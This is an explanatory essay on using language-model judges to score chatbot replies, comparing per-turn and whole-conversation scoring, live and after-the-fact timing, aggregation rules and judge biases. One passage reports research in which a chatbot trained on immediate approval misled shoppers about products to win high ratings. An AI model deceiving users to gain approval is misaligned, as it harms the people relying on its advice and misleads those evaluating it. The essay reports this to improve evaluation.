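# Scoring a Chatbot's Replies During a Conversation or After It Ends

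## What it means to score a conversation while it runs

A busy chatbot service produces far more text than its staff can read, so a second language model, known as a judge, now does much of the work of rating replies. The judge receives all or part of a conversation with written instructions and returns a score, often with a short explanation. It can score each reply while the conversation is still running, or read the full record after it ends. The score may concern correctness, safety, or appropriateness, meaning whether a reply suits this person at this moment. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 250 sources and listed scalable real-time evaluation among the things the field still had to develop.

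The practice predates large language models. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) rated spoken dialogue systems by combining task success with penalties for things such as repair utterances, and took the weights from users' satisfaction ratings. This worked for comparing systems, but *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction* (Schmitt, Schatz and Minker, 2011) argued that it could not rate a dialogue at an arbitrary point. *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge* (Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues) took up that problem with a contest in October 2015, in which six teams built detectors for replies that make a chat hard to continue. Language-model judges became common in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues) compared ratings from general-purpose models such as GPT-4 with thousands of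 human votes. *ChatChecker* (2025) still uses data from the breakdown contest, testing a language-model detector on dialogues from its fifth edition.

### The parts of a conversation

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support bot about an item bought 45 days ago, and the bot replies six times. In the third reply, the bot says the shop accepts returns for 60 days, but the actual policy allows 30. In the fourth and fifth, it explains how to pack the item and where to send it. In the sixth, it refuses the refund because the purchase is more than 30 days old.

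A turn is one user message together with the system's reply to it, so this conversation has six turns. Only the reply gets a score. The prefix is the conversation up to and including a given turn. The prefix at the third turn is (u₁, s₁, u₂, s₂, u₃, s₃), where u is a user message and s is a system reply. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) gives its detector such a prefix, made up of the history up to the user's latest message and the reply being tested. The detector's output includes a yes-or-no breakdown label and a confidence between 0 and 1.

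The transcript is the full record of a finished conversation, though what it includes depends on the system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts tool calls and intermediate results as well as the visible messages. It separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, a booking bot may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

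Other writers divide conversations differently. *Interaction Quality Estimation in Spoken Dialogue Systems Using Hybrid-HMMs* (Ultes and Minker, 2014) uses the "exchange", a system utterance followed by the user's answer to it. A scorer who rates the third reply as part of an exchange therefore also learns how the customer reacted to it, unlike a scorer who works by turns. Commercial monitoring tools add the terms "trace", usually the log of one turn, and "thread", the traces that make up one conversation.

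### Judges, rubrics and reference answers

The rubric is the written criteria and scale that the judge applies. "Rate this reply for helpfulness from 1 to 10" is a vague rubric. "Does every statement about returns match the shop's policy? Answer yes or no" is much more specific, and two people who applied it to the third reply would probably agree. Anthropic recommends evaluation tasks on which two experts working independently would reach the same verdict, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments.

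In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one reply or conversation alone. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gets a question and a response, reasons step by step, and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. In pairwise scoring, the judge reads two candidates and picks the better one; Zheng and colleagues also let it declare a tie. They note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 6 systems make 15 pairs and 12 make 66. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes. Both methods also have biases, such as a preference for the first answer in a pair.

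A live judge usually has to score each reply on its own, because the support bot sends the customer only one and the judge has nothing to compare it with unless the system drafts a second. Pairwise scoring fits better in development, where a team can run two versions of the bot on the same customer question.

A judge may also work with or without a reference answer, which is a prepared example of a good reply. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) write the general case as a function f(c, r, g) that turns the context c, the reply r and a human-written reference g into a score. A method that needs only c and r is reference-free. They explain that dialogue research moved toward reference-free methods because many different replies can suit the same moment, and a scorer should not penalize a good reply for differing from the reference. Walker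 and colleagues had raised a similar complaint in 1997, that an answer key ties the evaluation to one way of conducting the dialogue.

Still, a reference answer can help a great deal when a question has a right answer. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and found that it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. When they first had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then put that solution into the judge's prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4, an early model, could solve some of these problems on its own, but the answers it was judging misled it.

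Live support rarely has a reference answer, because nobody knows in advance what the customer will ask, but it does have a return policy. A judge with the policy text in its prompt is still reference-free in the sense of Yeh and colleagues, provided the policy counts as part of the context. A source of facts is easy to confuse with a reference answer, but it is the one that matters for the refund conversation.

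### Three separate choices

Anyone who builds such an evaluation has to decide what to score, when to score it, and what the scorer may read. These choices can be made separately, but people tend to combine them in one of two ways. "Scoring each reply" suggests a judge that runs live on the latest message, while "scoring the conversation" suggests one that reads everything afterwards.

A turn score rates a single reply, while a conversation score rates the whole conversation. The refund conversation yields six turn scores or one conversation score. Ultes and Minker worked with 200 recorded calls to a bus information line, which produced 4,885 labels when rated exchange by exchange. Choosing the better unit requires evidence about how well the scores agree with people, not just more labels. The two scores can also disagree for good reason. For example, Guan and colleagues describe an agent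 that answers every question correctly but still fails overall because its replies are confusing or inconsistent.

Live scoring happens while the conversation is going on, and after-the-fact scoring happens once it is over. The term "online" can be misleading because sources use it differently. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019) uses "online prediction" to mean an estimate made after each turn using no future information. LangChain, which makes the monitoring tool LangSmith, uses "online evaluator" for a judge that runs on a deployed bot's traffic, including one that runs after the conversation ends.

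Tools can only estimate when a chat has ended, because customers often just stop typing. LangSmith treats a conversation as complete after a set idle time, ten minutes by default and at least two. Grafana's monitoring product has a similar setting. If a customer leaves for fifteen minutes to find a receipt, a tool with a ten-minute limit will treat the chat as complete before they return.

Scorers also differ in what they may read: the reply alone, the prefix, the whole transcript, or something in between. These partial views can matter more than they seem to. Choi and colleagues feed their model the current turn plus a fixed number of earlier turns, three in their illustration. For the sixth reply of the refund conversation, that window would reach back just far enough to include the false promise in turn three. A window with only two earlier turns would exclude it.

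Zheng and colleagues had a related problem when they used GPT-4 to score answers to follow-up questions. When the two turns were split across separate prompts, GPT-4 struggled to locate the assistant's earlier reply. It made considerably fewer of these errors on the same scoring task when a single prompt contained the complete conversation and told it to concentrate on the second question.

Real evaluations combine the three choices in ways that neither package allows. Graduate students rated the 2006 bus calls from recordings, long after the calls had ended. But they rated every exchange from 1 to 5, and based each rating only on the dialogue up to that point. A team could rate last week's support chats the same way.

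A tool can also score a whole conversation before it ends. *Evaluation by Thread*, from the documentation of LangWatch, another monitoring tool, describes how each new trace can trigger a judge that receives the full thread so far. After the fourth turn of the refund conversation, that judge would rate the unfinished conversation as a whole. Langfuse's *Evaluating Multi-Turn Conversations* describes how a developer can pick a point in an ongoing conversation and evaluate the bot's response there. Live scoring does not require a language model. Schmitt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which users of a restaurant information system rated their satisfaction after every step, while the interaction paused.

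Two units, two timings and three choices of what the scorer reads make twelve combinations. Two are impossible because a live scorer can't read the whole transcript before the conversation ends. Two more are possible but unwise because they judge a conversation from a single reply.

### What each scorer can find in the refund conversation

Suppose the customer and the bot complete one turn a minute, the judge answers instantly, and the monitoring tool waits ten minutes before treating the conversation as over. The table shows how several scorers handle this example. "Policy" means the judge's prompt contains the shop's return policy.

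| Thing to score | What the judge reads | Earliest verdict | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 3 | The reply alone | Minute 3 | Nothing wrong: a clear, polite statement |
| Reply 3 | The prefix | Minute 3 | That the reply tells this customer a return is possible, but not that this is false |
| Reply 3 | The prefix and the policy | Minute 3 | The error, 60 days in place of 30, and that it affects this customer |
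| Conversation so far, at turn 4 | The prefix | Minute 4 | A helpful exchange that seems to be going well |
| Reply 6 | The reply alone and the policy | Minute 6 | A correct statement of the rule |
| Reply 6 | The prefix | Minute 6 | A contradiction with reply 3, but not which of the two is wrong |
| Whole conversation | The transcript and the policy | Minute 16 | The false promise, the turns spent on it and the refusal |

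Up to minute six, the judge can find something wrong only if it has the policy. Otherwise, more context only makes the third reply look more helpful. A live judge that has the policy can flag the error three turns before the refusal, or before the customer reads the reply if the system holds each message until the judge has scored it.

A scorer can detect some errors from the prefix alone, without an outside source. Higashinaka and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says how nice it is to go shopping alone and, two replies later, how much fun it is to go with somebody. A scorer can detect the contradiction between the refund bot's third and sixth replies in the same way, but only after the customer has packed the parcel.

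Because the sixth reply is correct, an evaluation that looks only at how the conversation ended will pass it despite the fault in the middle. LangSmith has an option that gives the judge only the first user message and the last reply, which greatly shortens the input. A judge given those two messages and the policy would see a question about a return and a correct refusal. A check of the outcome would also miss the fault, because the database shows no refund and the policy doesn't allow one.

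Reading the whole transcript to score the third reply also has a drawback, because the transcript includes the refusal that followed. That information helps a team trace what went wrong, but a live judge would not have it, so the resulting score can't be used to estimate what a live judge would have caught. To test a live judge on old conversations, the team has to cut off each transcript at the reply being scored. The breakdown challenge imposed the same restriction. Its data sometimes included later utterances, but the detectors could not use them because the organizers wanted to avoid breakdowns rather than recover from them.

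If the customer had bought the item 20 days ago, the third reply would have been just as false, but a prompt return would still have gone through. A judge with the prefix and the policy can distinguish these cases at minute three, because 45 days falls between the 30-day and 60-day limits and 20 days does not. A live score cannot reflect what happens after the cut, such as whether the customer relies on the answer or the bot corrects itself in the next reply.

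## Whether to score each reply or the whole conversation

In the refund conversation, only a score on the third reply could have exposed the false promise in time to correct it. But many conversations succeed or fail in ways that can't be seen in any single reply. Studies of human raters and of language-model judges mostly support using turn scores to find faults and a separate conversation score to judge whether the person got what they came for. Calculating the conversation score from turn scores alone has worked less well than using evidence from the whole conversation, especially for long conversations.

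### What each kind of score can reveal

*TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a restaurant bot whose second reply tells the user about a matching restaurant, although the database search returned nothing. Later replies overwrite the mistake, so the conversation scores 100% on Inform and Success, two standard measures of whether the bot has given correct results and complete details by the end. Scoring each turn would mark down the second reply, which would show anyone debugging the bot where to look.

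A bad reply can also belong to a good conversation. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which a user asks a voice assistant for the Giants score and hears about the New York football team. The user says they meant the San Francisco baseball team, and the assistant gives that team's last result and next game time. The first reply failed, but Komma and colleagues count this as a high-quality conversation because people misunderstand each other and clarify all the time.

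A judge that reads the earlier turns can catch contradiction and repetition while scoring a single reply. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) lists six failures to look for: contradicting an earlier fact, changing an earlier number, reversing a relationship (such as from "increases" to "decreases"), drifting off topic, ignoring the current question, and silently dropping an earlier constraint. The judge needs the earlier turns to detect all of these except ignoring the current question. The paper's system stores the facts from each turn in a graph and compares each new reply with the stored facts.

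The prefix is less helpful for judging whether the user eventually reaches a goal. It also doesn't help much with weaknesses too small to count against any one reply. For example, a conversation made up entirely of short answers can be dull, even though one short answer is hardly a fault.

It also matters whether people can rate the chosen unit consistently, because a team can't check a judge against human labels that contradict each other. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians label chatbot replies to users in a suicidal crisis. The clinicians' agreement on the final reply reached a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but their labels for individual turns were too unreliable to use. The researchers found that chatbots did worse in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges (68.5% against 74.2% of the weighted criteria), but without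 reliable labels for each turn they couldn't explain why.

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), by contrast, found that outside raters matched users' own satisfaction better when they rated single turns than when they rated whole sessions. The two results concern very different judgments. A reader can often tell from a search answer alone whether it was useful, but the right thing to say midway through a crisis may depend on what the chatbot says next.

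### Five ways of asking human raters

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared scores for individual replies with scores for whole conversations. Crowdworkers rated versions of BlenderBot, which are far weaker than current systems. Each worker played a persona, opened with "Hi!" and exchanged six messages each way with a bot.

In pairwise rating per turn, a worker saw two replies after every message, one from each of two models, and picked the better one. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. In pairwise rating of whole conversations, a worker read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. Smith and colleagues ran this once with conversations between a person and a bot and once with "self-chats", in which a model talks to itself. The two pointwise methods shared a session, in which workers marked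 each reply as they chatted and rated the bot from 1 to 5 at the end.

Each comparison was between the main model, a BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, and one of three others. The first was identical except that it had no minimum reply length, so its replies were shorter. The second had only 90 million parameters. The third was the same size as the main model but had learned only from Reddit, without fine-tuning on dialogue. The table gives the main model's win rate when workers judged which bot seemed more human. For the pointwise methods, Smith and colleagues estimated win rates by repeatedly sampling ratings of both models and counting how often the main model scored higher.

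| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, per turn | 79% | 54% | 93% |
| Pairwise, whole human-bot conversations | 77% | 61% | 54% |
| Pairwise, whole self-chats | 83% | 55% | 61% |
| Pointwise, per turn | 52% | 52% | 62% |
| Pointwise, whole conversation | 59% | 66% | 73% |

The largest gap is in the last column, where pairwise rating per turn gave 93% and pairwise rating of human-bot conversations gave 54%, barely above chance. The untuned model's replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is obvious to someone who is chatting and sees a sensible alternative on the screen, but easier to miss when reading someone else's conversation. The gap was smaller when they asked workers which bot they would prefer to talk to (93% against 70%).

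The 93% is partly a result of the counting method, which leaves out the bot's first reply, usually a greeting, and gives each conversation to the model that won more turns. The main model won 81% of individual choices, or 84% without the first reply. If five choices were independent and each had an 84% chance of favoring one model, the majority would favor that model 97% of the time. Majority counting therefore makes a clear preference look stronger. Still, 81% is far above 54%, and the two methods took about the same time, roughly six hours per model pair and question.

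For the models that differed in size, whole-conversation methods did slightly better, but these differences are less certain. A typical per-turn comparison had about 230 ratings, from about 39 conversations, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Smith and colleagues also judge a method to be better if the main model wins more often under it. They therefore assume that the main model is better than its opponents. That assumption is safe for the untuned model but less safe for the smaller one, because earlier tests on self-chats found no significant difference between it and the main model.

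The workers' ratings of single replies also helped predict their final rating, and ratings of later replies were generally stronger predictors. Smith and colleagues suggest this may be recency bias, where people remember the latest replies best. Later replies may also matter more because they show whether the bot has kept track of the conversation.

Finally, they mixed per-turn pairwise ratings with self-chat ratings at a ratio of 1 to 5. On humanness, the win rate against the untuned model was 65% with the mixture, up from 61% with self-chats alone but still far below 93%. The mixture gave win rates of 81% against the model with shorter replies and 55% against the smaller model. It was therefore a compromise, and not the best method for any of the three pairs.

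### Turning turn scores into a conversation score

A team that already has a score for each reply may want to combine them into one number per conversation. Suppose a judge uses a 1-to-5 scale to score six replies in each of two conversations. Conversation A gets 5, 5, 1, 5, 5, 5 and conversation B gets 4 for every reply.

| Rule | A | B | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.33 | 4.00 | A |
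| Minimum | 1 | 4 | B |
| Last reply only | 5 | 4 | A |
| Later turns weighted more | 4.43 | 4.00 | A |
| Majority of turns | Wins 5 | Wins 1 | A |

The weighted rule multiplies each score by its turn number, adds the results and divides by 21, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 6. If A's bad reply came last instead of third, A's mean would still be 4.33, but its weighted score would fall to 3.86 and B would win.

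*MT-Bench-101* (2024), a benchmark of 1,388 multi-turn dialogues, gives each conversation the score of its lowest-scoring reply, because one failed response can ruin a conversation whose turns depend closely on each other. That fits the refund case, where two later replies built on the false promise, but not the Giants example, where the user repaired the damage with one message. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), 43% of irrelevant replies were in conversations that left a satisfactory overall impression, compared with 96% of relevant ones.

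The minimum is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly scored 5% of good replies as 1, independently each time, 26% of flawless six-turn conversations would get a 1, as would 64% of flawless twenty-turn conversations. Shil and Samui require that length alone not raise or lower a conversation's score, and the minimum doesn't meet that requirement with any imperfect judge.

There is more evidence for giving later turns extra weight, at least when the aim is to predict satisfaction. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* also found that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than the turns before it. Shil and Samui give recent turns extra weight in their conversation score. Rein and colleagues score only the final reply, with the earlier turns as context, because good advice that appeared only in an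 abandoned earlier turn doesn't help the user. But a rule that predicts satisfaction can be a poor one for auditing correctness, because a false statement about medicine is just as false in an early turn.

A majority rule ignores how much better or worse each reply was. In the example, A loses one turn for its disastrous third reply, just as it would for a slightly weaker reply than B's. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) uses such a rule for audio. It cuts two recordings into overlapping snippets, has the judge compare them, and picks the conversation that wins more snippets. This makes long recordings manageable, but one terrible minute has little effect on the result.

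The choice of rule may matter less when a team only wants to rank several bots. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on conversations with three requests each. The best model completed 69.6% of individual requests, but all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. For pass-or-fail scores, requiring all three is the same as taking the minimum. Ranking the models by either percentage gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

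### Adding evidence from the whole conversation

Komma and colleagues tested several of these rules on conversations with Amazon's voice assistant. An existing model estimated the probability that each reply was defective, so here a high score is bad. They combined these estimates in four ways and compared the results with experts' ratings of 714 whole conversations. They also trained a new model that used information about each turn and the words of the whole conversation.

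The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are bad, and recall is the share of bad conversations that get flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of turn scores | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Later turns weighted more | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Last turn only | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
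| Flag if the mean or the last turn is bad | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Model with whole-conversation signals | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The paper's introduction compares 0.81 with 0.73 for turn signals alone, but the best combination in the paper's results reached 0.77, so the improvement over turn signals alone was four points, not eight. The combination found more of the bad conversations but also produced slightly more mistaken flags.

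A synthetic example from Komma and colleagues shows how averaging can fail. A user asks where a package is, then what is in it, then for a notification when it comes. The assistant answers the first and third requests but can't access the information for the second. The three replies get defect scores of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.01. Neither their mean, 0.27, nor the last score reaches the cutoff of 0.5, even though the researchers consider the second turn "fatal" to the conversation.

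Taking the worst turn would catch this case, but it would wrongly flag another of their examples. A user asks what milk costs, is told "$6", and then asks about organic milk. The turn model gave the good first answer a defect score of 0.90, possibly because the new question resembled a repeat of a failed request. The mean score of 0.55 would also flag the conversation, and the whole-conversation model made the same mistake with a score of 0.63.

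The whole-conversation model's advantage grew with conversation length. On ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate bad conversations from good ones, it led the best turn rule by 0.79 to 0.76 for conversations of up to three turns and by 0.84 to 0.69 for those of seven or more. Only 30 conversations were in the longer group, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Some of the model's lead may also come from the training itself, since it learned from 2,855 labeled conversations, while the turn rules had no training and a fixed cutoff.

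Older automatic metrics have a similar weakness. In *FineD-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022) note that most reference-free metrics correlated at about 0.3 to 0.6 with human ratings of single replies, but below 0.2 with ratings of whole dialogues. They suggest that a metric built for single replies doesn't model how utterances depend on each other, so averaging its scores can't reveal errors that become obvious only over the entire conversation.

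A language-model judge can use details from each reply without a fixed formula. In *CoReflect* (2026), the judge first writes a short observation about every reply, then uses these to list the conversation's strengths and weaknesses, and finally rates the conversation on each part of the rubric. It can therefore notice that the user recovered from a bad second reply, or that the bot never fixed it. A reviewer can also check the notes when a rating looks odd.

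TD-Eval scores individual replies and whole conversations separately. First, a judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it fits the conversation, agrees with the database and follows the service's policy. The judge then compares whole conversations from two systems and picks a winner or declares a tie. The results determine each system's Elo rating, a method used in chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one.

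Acikgoz and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with people's on 90 conversations containing 490 turns. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, which suits lopsided ratings, was 0.56 for turns and 0.57 for conversations. Another language-model method given similar criteria reached 0.43 and 0.44, and the traditional success measures reached 0.41 for conversations. In a separate round, the human raters' agreement with each other was also 0.56, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves. Nearly 90% of the ratings in that round were 4 or 5, so there were few bad replies on which to test agreement. The raters scored conversations one at a time, so the agreement figures don't test the judge's pairwise choices.

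The two steps gave somewhat different rankings. Of the seven models on the published leaderboard, Llama-3.1-405B had the second-highest average turn score but came fifth in the whole-conversation comparisons. GPT-4o, which was also the judge, had the fourth-highest turn score but came second in the comparisons. These positions are somewhat uncertain, because the Elo ratings in the paper's text differ from those on its leaderboard and put Mistral-Large second. Claude-3.5-Sonnet comes first in both sets of ratings.

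### A good conversation and a finished task

A conversation score can still fail to measure what matters if its rubric rewards the wrong things. ToolTurns contains 2,620 problems in which a user starts with a vague request, such as asking when "a big game" is, and later makes two follow-up requests. The tested model has to ask for missing details and call the right software tools. One judge rates the whole dialogue for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. A separate check measures whether the model fully met each request.

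The two measures ranked the nine models very differently, with a rank correlation of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the best quality score but completed 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate. GLM-5.2 was seventh on quality but completed 67.9%, the second-highest rate. Gholami and colleagues explain that a model can score well on consistency and efficiency by making a few sensible tool calls and writing a fluent answer, even if the answer isn't what the user wanted. On one problem, GPT-5.4-mini got a quality score of 0.925 out of 1 but failed all three requests.

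With only nine models, a single one can change the correlation a lot. Based on the published scores, leaving out GPT-5.4-mini raises it from 0.23 to 0.64. More generally, a model can rank first on quality while leaving over 40% of requests unfinished. Human annotators also agreed more with the completion judge (a kappa of 0.68) than with the quality judge (0.53), which is another reason to measure completion directly.

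The completion check has a limitation too, because the judge gets only the tool results for the current request. If a model correctly reuses a fact it looked up for an earlier request, the judge may find no evidence for it and fail the answer. All nine models scored lower on follow-ups than on first requests, and Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of the drop comes from this missing context.

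### What hindsight adds

Even a judge with the full transcript doesn't know what happened after the chat. A customer may be delighted with a bot's advice about a television until the television arrives without the promised 8K screen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured satisfaction before and after buyers learned the outcome, using 200 online participants in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking a chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

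Liang and colleagues compared two versions of the chatbot, one trained on feedback given immediately after a simulated chat and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model played the customer in both cases. Human participants rated the first version 3.74 right after the chat, but 2.65 once they knew the outcome. Their rating of the version trained with hindsight went from 3.69 to 3.71. The regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to return products, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

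A team that looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, and might have chosen the one that misled its customers. For the misleading chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between immediate ratings and how well the purchase served the buyer. The gap between ratings and outcomes may be smaller for a chatbot that nobody has trained to win immediate approval. Hindsight adds most when nobody can check the advice at the time, but here a judge with the product data could have caught a false claim about 8K as soon as the chatbot made it.

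Waiting for real outcomes can be slow, and letting people act on bad advice can harm them. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate what the customer does next and what happens as a result, and they show this to the rater before asking for a score. The simulation has to use the product data rather than the chatbot's claims, or the simulated customer could end up satisfied because of a false claim. They argue that even an imperfect simulation helps, because the chatbot can't improve its score by raising the customer's hopes.

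### Creating the situation to be tested

A judge that scores only finished conversations can't assess how the bot handles situations that never came up, such as a customer getting angry. An evaluator that takes part in the conversation can create those situations. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, using a life-simulation game with a family of five characters. Their judge played one family member and tested the others against 32 criteria, such as how a character responds to an insult.

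For each criterion, the judge looks up the relevant background, plans how to create a situation that tests the criterion, and carries out the plan through the game's ordinary dialogue and actions. For example, to test whether a character keeps its word, the judge might ask for a coffee and see whether the character brings one. If the judge has enough evidence, it returns a pass or a fail. Otherwise, it keeps trying different approaches until the session's time runs out.

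Ryu and colleagues compared the participating judge with two judges that could only examine records of ordinary play. One read the record once, and the other could search it. All three used the same language model and the same definitions of pass and fail. The participating judge reached a verdict in 92% of cases, compared with 56% for the judge that read the record once and 54% for the one that could search it. For conflicts and broken norms, which rarely arose on their own, the participating judge always reached a verdict, while the others did so about a fifth of the time.

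The participating judge's verdicts matched human labels in 70% of cases, compared with 33% for the one-time reader and 40% for the searcher. An undecided verdict counted as a mismatch, so much of this difference comes from the missing situations rather than poorer judgment. The gap was especially large for bad behavior. The participating judge identified 60% of the failures that people had labeled, compared with 8% for the one-time reader and 32% for the searcher. All three did poorly on memory, where the relevant evidence was spread over a long history.

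A judge that takes part in the conversation can also spoil its own test, for example by giving away the answer in a question like "You remember that I was upset yesterday, don't you?" Ryu and colleagues added a check that rejects such leading questions, as well as plans in which the judge itself does what it is supposed to test. Their method is meant for simulated worlds and similar test settings. A shop could use the same idea before launch by having a judge pose as a customer with an item that is too old to return. It would be a poor way to monitor conversations with real customers, because they didn't come to the shop to be tested.

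## Writing a judge for a single reply

The refund bot's third reply is polite, clear and on topic, but it gives the wrong deadline. A judge that gives the reply one overall score has to weigh its politeness against that error, and the score doesn't show how much each counted. A judge is more useful when it looks for a single kind of failure. After naming that failure, a team has to decide what the judge reads, what the rubric says, which scale to use and what form the answer takes. What the judge reads matters most, because no rubric can make up for missing evidence.

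### Naming one failure

For the refund bot, the failure could be defined as "makes a claim about returns that differs from the shop's policy". Relevance, tone, consistency with earlier replies and safety would each get their own judge, or at least their own question. The safety criteria have to account for harm that builds up over several turns.

Narrow questions also help a team find the faulty part of a system. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) describes a voice assistant in which one model supplies facts and a smaller model turns them into speech. Its judge rates three qualities of the speech separately, including how well it covers the facts, and is told not to penalize the speech for lacking information that the first model never supplied. A low coverage score therefore points to the smaller model, whereas a low score for "answer quality" could come from either model.

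### What the judge reads

A judge can label a reply without reading the earlier turns of the conversation. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) generated 2,160 fictional scenarios from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot contributed to serious psychological harm, and sent scripted user messages to four chatbots. GPT-5-mini then labeled each reply WORSENS, NEUTRAL or IMPROVES, depending on whether the reply made further harm more likely. The researchers deliberately gave the judge only the user's latest message, the reply and a description of the scenario. It labeled 37% of the replies WORSENS.

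Archiwaranguprok and colleagues left out the history because a chatbot's earlier bad replies may lower the judge's score for the next one. The score would then no longer show whether that reply suited the message it answered. In the refund conversation, for example, a judge that has just read the false promise could mark down the fourth reply's packing instructions even if they are accurate.

The scenario description gave the judge some of the context that the conversation history would have provided. In one scenario about suicide, the user mentions setting the utilities to autopay, writing down passwords and putting the deed to the house in a folder for a niece. One chatbot called this practical and responsible. That reply sounds harmless out of context, but a judge that knows the scenario is about suicide can recognize the warning signs in the user's message.

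However, the description also included the harmful behavior the scenario was based on and the expected ending. A live judge never has that information, so these scores can't show how well one would do, even though the judge being scored saw no later turns. A description for live use has to be limited to information the service has at the time. For the refund bot, it could be the order record, with the item and the purchase date.

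A judge should see the conversation history because many replies are unclear without it. If the bot says "Yes, that one", the judge has to know which items the customer and the bot have been discussing. The documentation for Pipecat, an open-source framework for building voice bots, gives the example of a bot that says only "That's four." An order record wouldn't help the judge interpret either reply.

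In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify people's messages in real multi-turn chats and found that 36.4% were largely self-contained. Many of the rest needed only the exchange just before them.

It is simpler to include the prefix every time than to have a model decide, message by message, whether the judge needs it, which adds another source of error. *SimXAI* (2026) tested a judge on chatbots that explain other models' predictions. The judge agreed with people on whether a question depended on earlier context about 90% of the time when the subject was sentiment analysis, but only 77% when it was heart rate prediction.

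Shil and Samui gave a GPT-4o judge either the latest message and reply alone or those plus all the earlier turns. With the history, the correlation between its turn scores and human ratings rose from 0.63 to 0.69 on MT-Bench, whose conversations have two turns, and from 0.57 to 0.66 on MultiChallenge, which has longer conversations. In a separate test for contradictions and drift, the history raised the judge's average F1 from 48 to 60 out of 100. That test used only six specially written conversations, and GPT-4o is an old model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current judges.

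Huang and colleagues found a case in which more history may have distracted the judge. They had GPT-5 compare two replies to the same message, one generated from the whole conversation and one from only the user's messages. When the judge read the whole conversation, it rated the second reply's quality modestly lower. When it read only the user's messages, it often rated the two about equally. It's unclear which verdict was right, because the judge with the full history may have favored replies that resembled earlier ones, or the judge without it may have missed what the user was referring to.

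For most single-reply judges, then, including the prefix is the better default. The team can limit the carryover that worried Archiwaranguprok and colleagues by putting the reply in its own field, marking the earlier turns as context, and telling the judge not to fail a reply for an earlier mistake. If the question concerns only the latest exchange, such as whether a reply contains a slur, the team can leave out the earlier turns.

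The judge shouldn't see earlier scores, even if it sees earlier turns. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on items such as code and forum comments, either in a fresh chat or after a run of earlier verdicts. The earlier verdicts shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. Temkit recommends starting a new context for every item.

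In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave judge models a random low score and a note that the text was a revision. Seven of eight models then scored the same text lower, and GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.41 points on a scale from 0 to 5. In a follow-up test, a warning to disregard the note and score didn't reduce the effect. A live judge should therefore score each turn in a separate call that includes the conversation so far but none of the judge's earlier verdicts.

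### Hiding what came later

Shil and Samui formally require a turn score to depend only on the prefix, a condition they call causality. If a team tests a live judge on old transcripts by sending the whole transcript and telling the judge to ignore everything after the third reply, the later turns are still in the prompt and can reveal the answer.

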